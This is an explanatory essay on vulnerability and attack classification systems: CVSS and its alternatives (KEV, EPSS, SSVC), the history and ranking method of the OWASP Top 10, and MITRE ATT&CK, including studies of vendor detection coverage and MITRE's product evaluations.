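Even a perfect formula would produce inconsistent scores if analysts rated the same flaw differently. Researchers asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw in an online survey, and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently. In a follow-up, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Differences in training or employer can't explain these changes, because each person was compared with their own earlier answers. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems and still considered it useful.

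Disagreements between organisations can be much larger. In *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a flaw that curl's security team had rated low because an attack required special circumstances. CISA's analysts gave it 9.1, and Stenberg had to ask them to lower it. The security team knew the code and had already published a severity rating, but the rating was a word, and downstream systems required a CVSS number.

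### The maintainers' reply and version 4.0

FIRST replies that nobody should use a base score alone. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity" and strongly recommends that organisations add information about current threats and their own systems. FIRST had already warned in the version 3.1 documents against using CVSS as the only measure of risk.

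This describes the design fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the standard as people use it, because the remedy requires each organisation to rescore its vulnerabilities for its own machines. Many organisations rely on a published score because they don't have the staff to do that.

FIRST released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, with changes meant to make it harder to mistake the base score for the whole assessment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification renames the temporal group "threat" and adds a supplemental group that gives context without changing the score. If a user enters no threat information, the calculation uses the worst case. New labels show whether a score includes threat or environmental metrics.

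The base metrics no longer include Scope. Analysts instead rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. They also distinguish attacks that require the victim to do something unusual from those that require only normal use of the system. FIRST replaced the old scoring formula by having experts rank 270 groups of similar combinations of metric values. Software looks up the group a vulnerability belongs to and adjusts the score within it.

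Three years later, adoption of version 4.0 is still patchy. Praetorian's list of which scores to use for payment card scans, in order, doesn't include it. If a vendor published only a 4.0 score, the scanning company would have to calculate one under version 3.1.

### Measures placed beside the score

Three additions address what the base score leaves out. The simplest is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which CISA created with the 2021 order. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy such as an update. The order was a binding operational directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey. By default, it gave them two weeks to fix newly listed flaws, or six months for flaws whose CVE numbers were assigned before 2021.

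The catalogue is based on evidence of actual attacks, so it produces few false alarms, but it can list a flaw only after somebody has been attacked. That delay can be harmful, since CISA's own figures show that attackers were using 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains alongside CVSS, uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes new estimates daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, online mentions, available attack code and the CVSS metrics. EPSS does not estimate damage. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation, as they can with CVSS, because FIRST does not release the data or the model. A fourth version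 of the model appeared in March 2025.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a decision tree, in which the answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action. Spring and several of the colleagues who criticised CVSS designed it. In CISA's version, the questions include whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. The answers lead to one of four instructions, which range from monitoring the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible. Different users need different trees. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) explains that a software vendor deciding whether to write a patch considers the effect on customers, while a company deciding whether to install one considers how exposed its own systems are.

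### A firm with 1,000 open vulnerabilities

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) compared scoring systems by effort, coverage and efficiency. Effort is the number of flaws a rule selects for fixing. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects, not the share of a catalogue that a security product claims to detect. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In that first test, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more required 813 fixes and covered 25% of exploited flaws. EPSS could reach the same coverage with 181 fixes.

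*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced the third version of EPSS, found that patching all CVEs with a CVSS score of 7 or more covered 82.1% of exploited flaws but meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs, or 110,000. Patching those with an EPSS score of at least 0.088, meaning an 8.8% chance of exploitation within 30 days, gave about the same coverage but meant fixing only 7.3% of CVEs, just under 14,000.

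If a firm had 1,000 open vulnerabilities in the same mix, attackers would exploit 40 of them at CISA's upper figure of 4%.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws fixed | Exploited flaws missed | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more | 581 | 33 | 7 | about 6% |
| EPSS 0.088 or more | 73 | 33 | 7 | about 45% |

The firm would make 508 fewer fixes without missing any more exploited flaws. If attackers exploit only 1.4% of flaws, as VulnCheck estimated in 2026, each rule would catch about 11 of the 14 exploited flaws, and the efficiencies would drop to about 2% and 16%, still a ratio of roughly eight to one.

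A firm can also compare CVSS and EPSS at a similar amount of work. In the 2023 comparison, fixing flaws with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more covered 33.5% of exploited flaws with an efficiency of 6.1%, while fixing flaws chosen by EPSS covered 90.4% with an efficiency of 24.1%.

These figures may be hard to match in practice. The developers of EPSS produced them, and chose the 0.088 threshold because it matched the coverage of CVSS, whereas a firm has to choose its threshold before it knows what attackers will do. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a stricter comparison in which each score could select only 5% of the eligible flaws. For 2025, EPSS selected 16 of 40 exploited flaws and CVSS selected 5. In a smaller first-quarter group, CVSS selected 4 of 11 and EPSS selected 3. EPSS still looks like the better guide overall, but 16 out of 40 is far below 90%, and the first-quarter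 group is too small to show much.

Martinuz and Ceravolo also found a more basic problem with ranking by CVSS. Of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at exactly 9.8, so the tie-breaking rule, perhaps the date or the order of the CVE numbers, decided most of the list. Even the luckiest way of breaking the ties would have raised the CVSS result only from 5 to 9. Most of the scores came from organisations other than the NVD, and without them CVSS would have caught only one exploited flaw. This reliance on other organisations matters more now that NIST no longer routinely adds its own score.

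### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced its 2021 directive and an older one, BOD 19-02, which had set deadlines by severity. The new directive bases each deadline on four criteria: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. The last three closely resemble questions in CISA's SSVC tree. EPSS is not among the criteria, and *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

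The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies have three days to fix an exploited flaw on an exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or would gain total control, and two weeks otherwise. If attackers would gain total control, the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait for the machine's next major upgrade. Some vendors take longer than three days to write a patch, so an agency may have to disconnect a system it needs. CISA also ended its weekly vulnerability bulletin on 28 September, a decision that *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) linked to the new directive.

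### Why the score outlasts its critics

CISA dropped the severity rule almost five years after it launched the KEV catalogue. The 2021 directive explicitly left BOD 19-02 in force, so agencies had to satisfy both. That overlap probably made the change easier, because by 2026 agencies had years of practice with the catalogue. It also helped that one organisation wrote the rule, ran the catalogue and could revoke the old directive.

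The payment card threshold has no such exit. Young's slides contain the line "Severity ≠ Risk without context" and recommend KEV and EPSS for ranking flaws inside a company's network, yet they keep the cut-off of 4.0 for external scans. A strict minimum is defensible for internet-facing machines because they are more exposed, even if many of the flaws it catches would never attract an attacker. But the threshold also survives because merchants, scanning companies and banks have to agree on who passed. EPSS would serve them badly because its estimates change daily, so a shop could pass one day and fail the next without touching its systems. A base score doesn't change with attackers' current activity, which makes it useful in a contract but a poor guide to risk.

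So critics have had more success adding measures than removing the score, and the added measures can become rigid requirements too. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, is making rules that match the new directive mandatory by 7 December. The directive also tells agencies to check whether their contracts need changes, as Inside Privacy notes, so its four questions may soon apply to private contractors. CISA has at least promised to reassess the deadlines against data every year, a review that the card council's threshold does not appear to have had. But CISA also supplies the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed the move away from CVSS, told Mascellino that deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff left it unclear who would check that agencies were really assessing risk.

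## The ranked list of web application risks (OWASP Top 10)

The OWASP Top 10 ranks broad kinds of mistakes in web applications, whereas a CVSS score rates a single flaw. The list is for developers and managers who may never look up a CVE number. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, published the first edition in January 2003 and the eighth in 2025.

### From awareness document to payment card rule

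In *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, the press release for the list's first edition, Williams (2003) said that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks but forgot the applications. A firewall has to let ordinary web requests through, and those requests can contain attacks. Steve Christey, a co-founder of CVE, hoped that customers would use the list to set minimum expectations and see which vendors fell short.

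Organizations adopted the list within about a year. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission recommended that all companies use the list and make sure their partners did too. Other adopters included British Telecom, Sun Microsystems and two American universities. OWASP invited others to join the companies that had adopted the list "as a minimum standard".

The payment card industry went furthest in adopting the list. Version 1.1 of its security standard, quoted in the blog post *Application Security* (2007), has a requirement for web developers that follows the 2004 list nearly item by item, starting with unvalidated input and broken access control. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2004)* describes the 2004 list as "required for compliance" with the standard.

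By then OWASP had changed its tone. In the next edition, OWASP (2007) called the document educational and "not a standard", and asked readers not to adopt it as policy without talking to OWASP first. But the card rule was already influencing the list. OWASP included two cryptography categories at ranks that it said the raw data did not support, partly because cryptography mistakes caused trouble with card compliance.

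The payment card rule changed more slowly than the OWASP list. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) still used labels from OWASP's 2007 edition, such as "insecure cryptographic storage" and "failure to restrict URL access", which OWASP had since renamed or merged. This looks like only mild ossification, since a note in the standard required companies to follow current best practice wherever it had changed. The standard also kept buffer overflows, which OWASP had dropped in 2007, but that section covered all software, not only web applications.

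The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) replaced the ten items with a few broad classes of attack, which it said were not exhaustive. It lists cross-site scripting under attacks on business logic, whereas OWASP classifies it as injection. A company that reports under both schemes has to classify the same flaw in two ways.

OWASP now describes the list as "the bare minimum" for a coding or testing standard. One limitation is that some entries can't be tested. Insecure Design, for example, covers mistakes people make before writing code, and a tester looking at the finished program often can't tell a bad design from a good design implemented badly. OWASP therefore discourages vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue". It recommends the longer Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), whose requirements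 testers can check.

NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a consultant who tests web applications, takes the same view from the seller's side. Of the ten categories, outside testers can help most with access control, injection and authentication. Insecure design and poor logging normally fall outside a penetration test, in which a hired specialist attacks the system to find its flaws. A customer who orders a test "according to the Top 10" is therefore asking for a service the tester mostly can't provide.

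### How OWASP ranks the categories

The first edition drew on MITRE's CVE data, and the 2007 edition based its ranking mostly on MITRE's count of flaw types for 2006. Since 2010, OWASP has ranked flaws by risk, not only by how common they are (OWASP, 2013). The current method combines test results, severity data and a survey (OWASP, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*, 2025).

Security companies and other contributors supplied test results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each weakness type, identified by its CWE number, they reported how many applications they had tested in a year and how many had at least one instance. The incidence rate is the share of tested applications with at least one instance. If 60 of 2,000 tested applications have the weakness, the rate is 3%. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. OWASP ignores repeats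 because a raw count would largely reflect who had used automated tools, which report every occurrence of a flaw, while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once.

OWASP then spent several months sorting the weakness types into categories. The ten categories of 2025 contain 248 weakness types, with 5 to 40 in each. The team preferred root causes to symptoms, so the list includes, for example, Cryptographic Failures rather than "sensitive data exposure", which is often the result.

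To measure exploitability and damage, OWASP grouped CVE records from the NVD by weakness type and averaged their CVSS exploit and impact scores. This brings in some of the weaknesses of CVSS. OWASP found that impact scores are almost 1.5 points higher on average under version 3 than under version 2, and it had to blend the two. A weakness whose recorded flaws are mostly recent may therefore look more damaging than an equally harmful one with older records. OWASP couldn't use version 4.0 because it no longer readily gives separate exploit and impact scores. The next edition will also have to work with an NVD that no longer enriches every record.

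The ranking depends on more than incidence. Cryptographic Failures came fourth with a rate of 3.80%, behind Broken Access Control in first (3.73%) and Security Misconfiguration in second (3.00%).

OWASP chooses eight of the ten risks from test data and two from a survey of practitioners, because test data lag behind new attacks. Before a new kind of attack appears in the data, somebody has to discover it, work out how to test for it, build the test into a tool and run the tool on many applications, which can take years. Some risks, such as poor logging, may never show up in test results. Survey respondents voted poor logging in again in 2025. They also voted overwhelmingly for software supply chain failures, such as an attacker tampering with a component that many programs use. That category had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average exploit and impact scores, and it ranked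 third.

The survey is a sensible correction for lag, but it rests on few people. It had 221 respondents in 2025, according to the software company Kapernikov, compared with more than 500 in 2017 (OWASP, 2017). OWASP was already overriding the data in 2007, when it ranked cross-site request forgery fifth even though it was 36th in MITRE's figures. In this attack, a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a bank transfer. OWASP argued that the figures understated how common the flaw was and that developers should start protecting against it immediately.

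### What a change of rank means

Injection, cross-site scripting (XSS) and broken access control have been on the list in some form since the start. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant a script in a page, for instance in a comment, so that other visitors' browsers run it. Access control checks whether logged-in users are allowed to do what they ask to do. Without it, a customer might read a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the page address. *UOTD* (Frank, 2003), a mailing-list message, preserves the order of the first edition.

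| Edition | Injection | Cross-site scripting | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2004 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2007 | 2 | 1 | 4 and 10, as two categories |
| 2010 | 1 | 2 | 4 and 8 |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 | 5, as one category again |
| 2021 | 3 | Merged into injection | 1 |
| 2025 | 5 | Merged into injection | 1 |

A risk's rank in the OWASP Top 10 can change just because OWASP regroups its categories. In 2007, OWASP split access control, which had been in second place, into two categories that ranked fourth and tenth, making it look like less of a problem. The clearest case is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a web server to send requests on the attacker's behalf, often to machines that outsiders can't reach. It entered the list in tenth place in 2021 and moved to first in 2025 because OWASP merged it into Broken Access Control.

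Injection fell from first place to fifth between 2017 and 2025. Some of the fall may reflect a real decline, but the category absorbed cross-site scripting (XSS) during that period, and OWASP notes that it has more CVE records than any other category. OWASP describes XSS as frequent but low in impact, and SQL injection as rare but high in impact. The rank of the combined category describes neither well, and a manager could not use it to show that SQL injection had declined.

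A new data source can also change a category's rank. Security misconfiguration was tenth in 2004 and dropped off the list in 2007 because it ranked 29th in MITRE's figures. It returned in 2010 and reached second place in 2025. CVE lists flaws in published products. A careless setting on one company's server doesn't normally get a CVE number, though tests of running applications can find it, so the 2007 figures could hardly have shown how common the problem was.

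NVISO counts 12 categories added since 2003 and only 7 removed, so OWASP had to merge others to keep the list at ten. Half of the current categories cover more than 30 weakness types each. OWASP has good reasons to use broad categories, because some weaknesses don't exist in every programming language and testers often file the same flaw under different CWE numbers. But readers can't follow one flaw from edition to edition. The incidence rates that OWASP now collects for single weakness types would show change over time much better than the ranks do.

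### Did naming the flaws reduce them?

In a 2007 paper for MITRE, *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, Christey proposed that label for flaws that were already well known and well documented, obvious, simple to attack, and findable within minutes. The simplest forms of SQL injection and cross-site scripting qualified. Both had been in the Top 10 for four years, and developers were still writing them into new products.

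They were still doing so in 2024. That March, after the MOVEit thefts, CISA and the FBI published a "secure by design" alert on SQL injection. The alert noted that others had considered the flaw unforgivable since at least 2007, and it urged software makers to eliminate the whole class of flaw, not just fix instances as they turned up. A similar alert on cross-site scripting followed in September. The agencies evidently thought that awareness had not been enough, even after two decades of lists.

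MITRE's own ranking supports the same conclusion. The CWE Top 25 ranks single weakness types and does not use surveys. It has been an annual list since 2019, according to *OWASP Top Ten*, a set of lecture slides from Radboud University. MITRE counts how often each type is the root cause in a set of CVE records, takes the average CVSS score of those records, rescales both figures to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies them. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) reports that the latest set contains 39,080 records, published between June 2024 and June 2025. Cross-site scripting has been first or second every year since 2019. SQL injection was sixth from 2019 to 2021, third from 2022 to 2024, and second in 2025.

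A weakness can rise in these ranks without programmers getting worse, because other weaknesses fall or researchers look harder for it. The number of web applications has also grown. The ranks conflict with OWASP's finding that SQL injection is now infrequent in tested applications, possibly because the two sources cover different software. OWASP's data come largely from companies that pay for testing, while a CVE record can concern any published product, including an add-on that one volunteer maintains. SQL injection may have become rare among organisations with a security budget and stayed common elsewhere.

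There is no evidence that naming SQL injection or cross-site scripting came close to eliminating either, but it is harder to tell whether naming reduced them. The list reached companies, regulators and universities at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of developers who had never heard of it. Both flaws might have been far more common without the list.

### Where the design changed

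The evidence is better for changes that make a flaw hard to write. A parameterised query, the defence against SQL injection, sends the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the programmer doesn't have to recognise dangerous input. The 2018 payment card standard named parameterised queries as something assessors should look for, which gave developers more specific guidance than the word "injection".

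Cross-site scripting has a similar remedy, called escaping. Before a program puts a visitor's text into a page, it replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes that make the browser display the text rather than run it. In 2007 OWASP told developers to escape all user-supplied data themselves, and forgetting a single field could leave an application vulnerable. Many modern frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build applications, now escape output by default, so a developer has to switch the protection off to leave output unescaped. According to NVISO, introducing SQL injection or cross-site scripting in such a framework "almost requires additional effort".

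OWASP removed cross-site request forgery from the list in 2017 because many frameworks had built in defences and testers found it in only about 5% of applications. But those defences protect only the applications that use them, and cross-site request forgery still ranked third in the 2025 CWE Top 25, which is based on CVE records. Application tests and CVE records disagree in the same way about SQL injection.

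The best-measured case is outside web applications, in Google's Android operating system. In languages such as C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or use memory after releasing it. Attackers can often use these memory-safety bugs to take control of a device. Google began writing new parts of Android in languages that prevent most such bugs, especially Rust, and mostly left the old code in place. Memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Their yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall merely because other bugs multiplied. Google estimated that its Rust code had less than one-thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code.

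Most of these bugs are in new or recently changed code, so Google did not need to rewrite everything. Because older code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws, changing how developers write new code can lower the number of these bugs within a few years.

Buffer overflows, the best-known memory-safety bugs, left the web Top 10 in 2007, so being on that list does not explain their decline on Android. Cross-site scripting was on the list throughout and remains at the top of MITRE's. Naming a flaw was therefore not enough to remove it, and a top-ten list was not necessary either. Categories still helped. Google could report a falling share of memory-safety bugs only because its engineers had agreed on which bugs to count, and somebody has to see that thousands of flaws are the same mistake before redesigning a tool to prevent it. The people best placed to act on a category may be the few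 who make languages and frameworks, rather than the millions of developers to whom OWASP addressed the list.

### Attention, budgets and a first syllabus

In an interview reported in Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), Andrew van der Stock, who has worked on the list since the 2007 edition, defends it as a rough map showing beginners where they are "most likely to get mugged". By that modest standard, there is strong evidence that the list has drawn attention. Regulators and companies adopted it within a year, and university courses still teach from it. OWASP has reused the format for mobile applications, programming interfaces and, more recently, language models.

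The evidence on budgets is indirect. In 2004 OWASP asked project managers to set aside time and money for training, testing and code review. The card standard later made some of this compulsory. Its 2018 version required annual training in secure coding for developers, and companies with public web applications had to pay for either regular security reviews or an automated product that blocks attacks. Much of the content of these requirements came from the OWASP list. But spending more doesn't necessarily mean fewer flaws. Out-Law, a legal news service, cites the American supermarket chain Hannaford, which passed its card audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to attackers. The breach shows that passing the audit did not mean a company was safe, but one case can't show that the OWASP items in the standard were useless.

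OWASP reports "noticeable improvements" in how the industry plans for security since it added Insecure Design to the list in 2021, but it gives no figures, and the industry was already moving in that direction. It attributes the apparent decline in authentication failures to standardised frameworks, which are also a change in design.

The usual objection is that teams address only the ten listed risks. *Is the OWASP top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?* (Sane, 2020) tested the list's completeness by comparing it with the weaknesses behind flaws recorded in the NVD. That test is fair for a coding standard but harsh for an introduction. Even the broad categories of the 2025 list include only 248 of the 968 weakness types in MITRE's dictionary, about a quarter. Many of the rest have little to do with web applications, but a team that also maintains software in C would find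 little in the list about the most dangerous mistakes in that code.

A gap in the list does harm only if people treat the list as complete, and Sane's comparison can't show how many do. Van der Stock thinks the mistake is common. He said people think "That's all I need to do" because the document is approachable and has only ten items. NHS Digital's guidance, *OWASP top 10 vulnerabilities*, calls the list a good starting point for health organisations, but also tells them to act on security alerts and to have every web server or site tested. Van der Stock said teams past the beginner stage should probably stop using the Top 10 and move to the lowest level of the ASVS.

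## MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour

MITRE has published ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, since 2015. OWASP wrote its Top 10 for people who build software, while ATT&CK is for people who defend networks that attackers may already have entered, such as analysts who study intruders and engineers who write alert rules.

### A spreadsheet from Fort Meade

In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment called FMX inside part of its corporate network, where staff could test ways of detecting intruders. They assumed that a determined attacker would get in, and concentrated on what happened next. In regular exercises, a red team played the attacker and a blue team tried to catch it.

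During a 2013 exercise at MITRE's site in Fort Meade, Maryland, observers noticed that the red team wasn't behaving like real attackers. They asked it to change its methods, but project leader Adam Pennington recalls in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* that they had no shared vocabulary for explaining what they wanted. They took new scenarios from records of real attacks. The exercise ended with a basic Excel spreadsheet that grew into ATT&CK.

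Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK*, MITRE's own account of the design, that both teams used the resulting model. The red team planned its attacks with it, and the blue team measured its progress by asking "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" ATT&CK was therefore used to measure detection from the start, but only for one team on one network, with a red team available to check the results.

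The first public version had 96 techniques under nine tactics and dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE later added other operating systems, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as obtaining passwords (Credential Access). A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the method. A procedure is what a particular attacker did, including the tool and the command.

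In an example from Strom and colleagues, the espionage group APT28 uses PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, to insert code into the process that handles logins (lsass.exe) and copy passwords from its memory. The tactic is Credential Access, the technique is OS Credential Dumping, and the sub-technique is LSASS Memory. The same procedure also falls under the separate entries for PowerShell and Process Injection. A procedure can therefore belong to several entries at once, and a technique can serve more than one tactic.

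MITRE added sub-techniques in 2020 because some techniques were very broad and others very narrow, and the chart listing them all had become too large to take in. Each sub-technique has only one parent, which keeps the structure manageable.

Strom and colleagues describe ATT&CK as a mid-level model. More general models divide an attack into a few phases, which are too vague for an engineer to know what to look for. Databases of exploits describe particular flaws but not how attackers use them in a larger operation. SQL injection, for example, has its own entry in the catalogue of weakness types but no technique of its own in ATT&CK. MITRE considered giving it one but decided that, for a defender, SQL injection is just one way to break in through a vulnerable internet-facing program. MITRE included it under Exploit Public-Facing Application instead, the label that the FBI and CISA gave to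 the MOVEit thefts.

An entry normally needs evidence that attackers have used the technique. Most of the evidence comes from public incident reports, and MITRE doesn't accept leaked or classified material about attackers. But MITRE may include a technique if the only reports of its use are private, or if attackers are probably using it and nobody has reported it. It may also include techniques from published red-team research that no attacker is known to have used. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* justifies this last exception on the grounds that attackers often adopt new techniques quickly.

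The evidence rule keeps out attacks that work only in theory, but it makes the catalogue depend on what victims and security companies choose to publish. Strom and colleagues say that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Reports about Linux and Mac systems are also much scarcer than those about Windows. Until 2019 the catalogue had no tactic for destroying or locking up data, because it had grown out of research on espionage. MITRE added one, called Impact, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had become a serious problem.

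### From a report to a rule to a test

Suppose an attacker breaks into a manufacturing company. Most of the steps below are adapted from examples in Strom and colleagues, and the first resembles the start of a simulated intrusion in a 2025 MITRE test, as described by Sophos.

| What the attacker does | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an employee an e-mail that seems to come from the IT department, with a link to a fake login page | Initial Access | Phishing |
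| Logs in with the stolen password | Initial Access | Valid Accounts |
| Runs the Windows command ipconfig to see the machine's network settings | Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery |
| Creates a scheduled task that restarts the attacker's program every morning | Persistence | Scheduled Task/Job |
| Copies more passwords from the memory of lsass.exe | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping |
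| Uses one of them to open a remote session on a file server | Lateral Movement | Remote Services |
| Clears the server's event log | Defense Evasion (until 2026) | Indicator Removal |
| Sends the files out through the program's control connection | Exfiltration | Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The firm that investigates the break-in publishes a report that uses these labels. An engineer at a bank that has never dealt with the manufacturer reads it and wants to know whether the bank would notice someone clearing a log. The entry for Indicator Removal lists other groups that have used the technique and the kinds of data that could reveal it.

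The engineer then writes a detection rule. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, reproduces one from the security product Carbon Black. It raises an alert when somebody runs the Windows program wevtutil with an instruction beginning with "cl", for "clear log". It excludes commands containing either of two phrases that appear when administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons. The rule is labelled Indicator Removal.

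A tester can look up the same label in Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, run a matching command on a spare machine, and see whether the alert appears. The shared label helps the investigator, the engineer and the tester coordinate even if they don't know one another. This benefit is unusually clear because, before the framework, observers at Fort Meade had trouble explaining the same thing to colleagues in their own exercise.

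Strom and colleagues advise against identifying an attack group by its techniques alone, since many groups use the same ones. Not every technique should trigger an alert, either. Administrators routinely run ipconfig, so an alert for each use would overwhelm analysts. Strom and colleagues suggest that logging each use for later reference may be enough. Even so, a log of ipconfig commands could miss an attacker who gets the same information through PowerShell.

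### What "covered" means

Strom and colleagues say ATT&CK can be used to compare security products before buying them. They also warn that covering every technique is "unrealistic" and that ATT&CK isn't a checklist. The use and the warning are compatible, but security professionals and vendors took up the use more readily. In a 2020 survey of security professionals, 57% said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used it in advertising.

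Their 2024 study examined the rules that three commercial products use to detect attacks on computers, along with the rules in Sigma, a public collection anyone can contribute to. The rules dated from October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques. The researchers counted a technique as covered if at least one rule carried its label.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of ATT&CK |
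|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

A single rule is a low bar for counting a technique as covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had only one rule. Vendors also considered many of their own rules minor. When the researchers counted only rules that a vendor had marked as high risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Carbon Black doesn't give risk scores, so the researchers filtered its rules by severity instead, and its coverage fell only to 46%.

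None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and tried to work out why, sometimes finding several reasons for one technique. For 21 techniques, the suggested ways of detecting the attack don't work well, and MITRE itself says so for 14 of those. Thirteen involve systems such as cloud servers, which a program on an employee's laptop can't observe. Eight take place on other people's platforms. For example, an attacker who studies a company's staff on social media leaves no trace on the company's computers. Nine depend on which applications a customer runs. The detection advice for nine is too vague to turn into a rule. The researchers couldn't explain two of the gaps.

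A vendor could claim 100% coverage by writing rules for these techniques anyway, but the rules would produce false alarms or catch very little. So a product with lower coverage may well be better.

The researchers also checked whether the products used the labels in the same way. They found 37 threats, such as pieces of malware or hacking groups, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and for only one did the labels match completely. For the nine threats named in all three products' rules, only 4 of 141 labels were common to all three. The rules for FIN7, a criminal group, were labelled with 14 different techniques, and no two products shared any of them.

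These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a group like FIN7 does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different parts of its work. But Virkud and colleagues also found rules that detect the same action under different labels. One Windows command, which attackers use to take over another user's permissions, would set off a rule in all three products, and several labels describe it reasonably. Carbon Black and Elastic use Access Token Manipulation, while Splunk uses Command and Scripting Interpreter and also Create or Modify System Process.

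In another case, Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files the behaviour under Command and Control, which would lead an analyst to suspect that an intruder was controlling the machine remotely. Splunk files it under Exfiltration, which would lead an analyst to suspect data theft.

The study's main finding is that two products listed as covering the same technique don't consistently detect the same threats. Products may also label the same attack with different techniques. The study compared labels without testing the products against attacks, so it can't show which product detects more. It also covers only three vendors at one point in time. Still, it undermines comparisons between vendors' coverage percentages.

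One MITRE employee told the researchers that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That is plausible for somebody investigating an alert, who can learn something from either label, but inconsistent labels don't help a buyer. A company that assesses cyber risk said its customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean they were 90% secure.

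### The product evaluations

MITRE also tests products directly, which should avoid some of these problems. It began its ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019 because other testers each used their own methods and their results were hard to compare. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how the work is divided among teams. One team picks real attackers and reconstructs their methods from published intelligence. Another builds the tools and carries out the intrusion on a simulated company network. A third works out what a product should detect at each step.

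Vendors volunteer for the test, and MITRE tells them in advance which attackers it will imitate. They can also adjust their products during the test, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). These rules are reasonable if the aim is to help vendors improve, but they make the results a poor guide to how a product performs against an attacker nobody has prepared for.

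MITRE publishes detailed results and has always said that it does not rank vendors, but vendors used the results to rank themselves. In 2022 SentinelOne reported detecting 108 of 109 steps. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100%. They counted any detection as a success, even if the product had logged the step without explaining it in an alert. The averages were 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023, so a high score still distinguished a product from its competitors.

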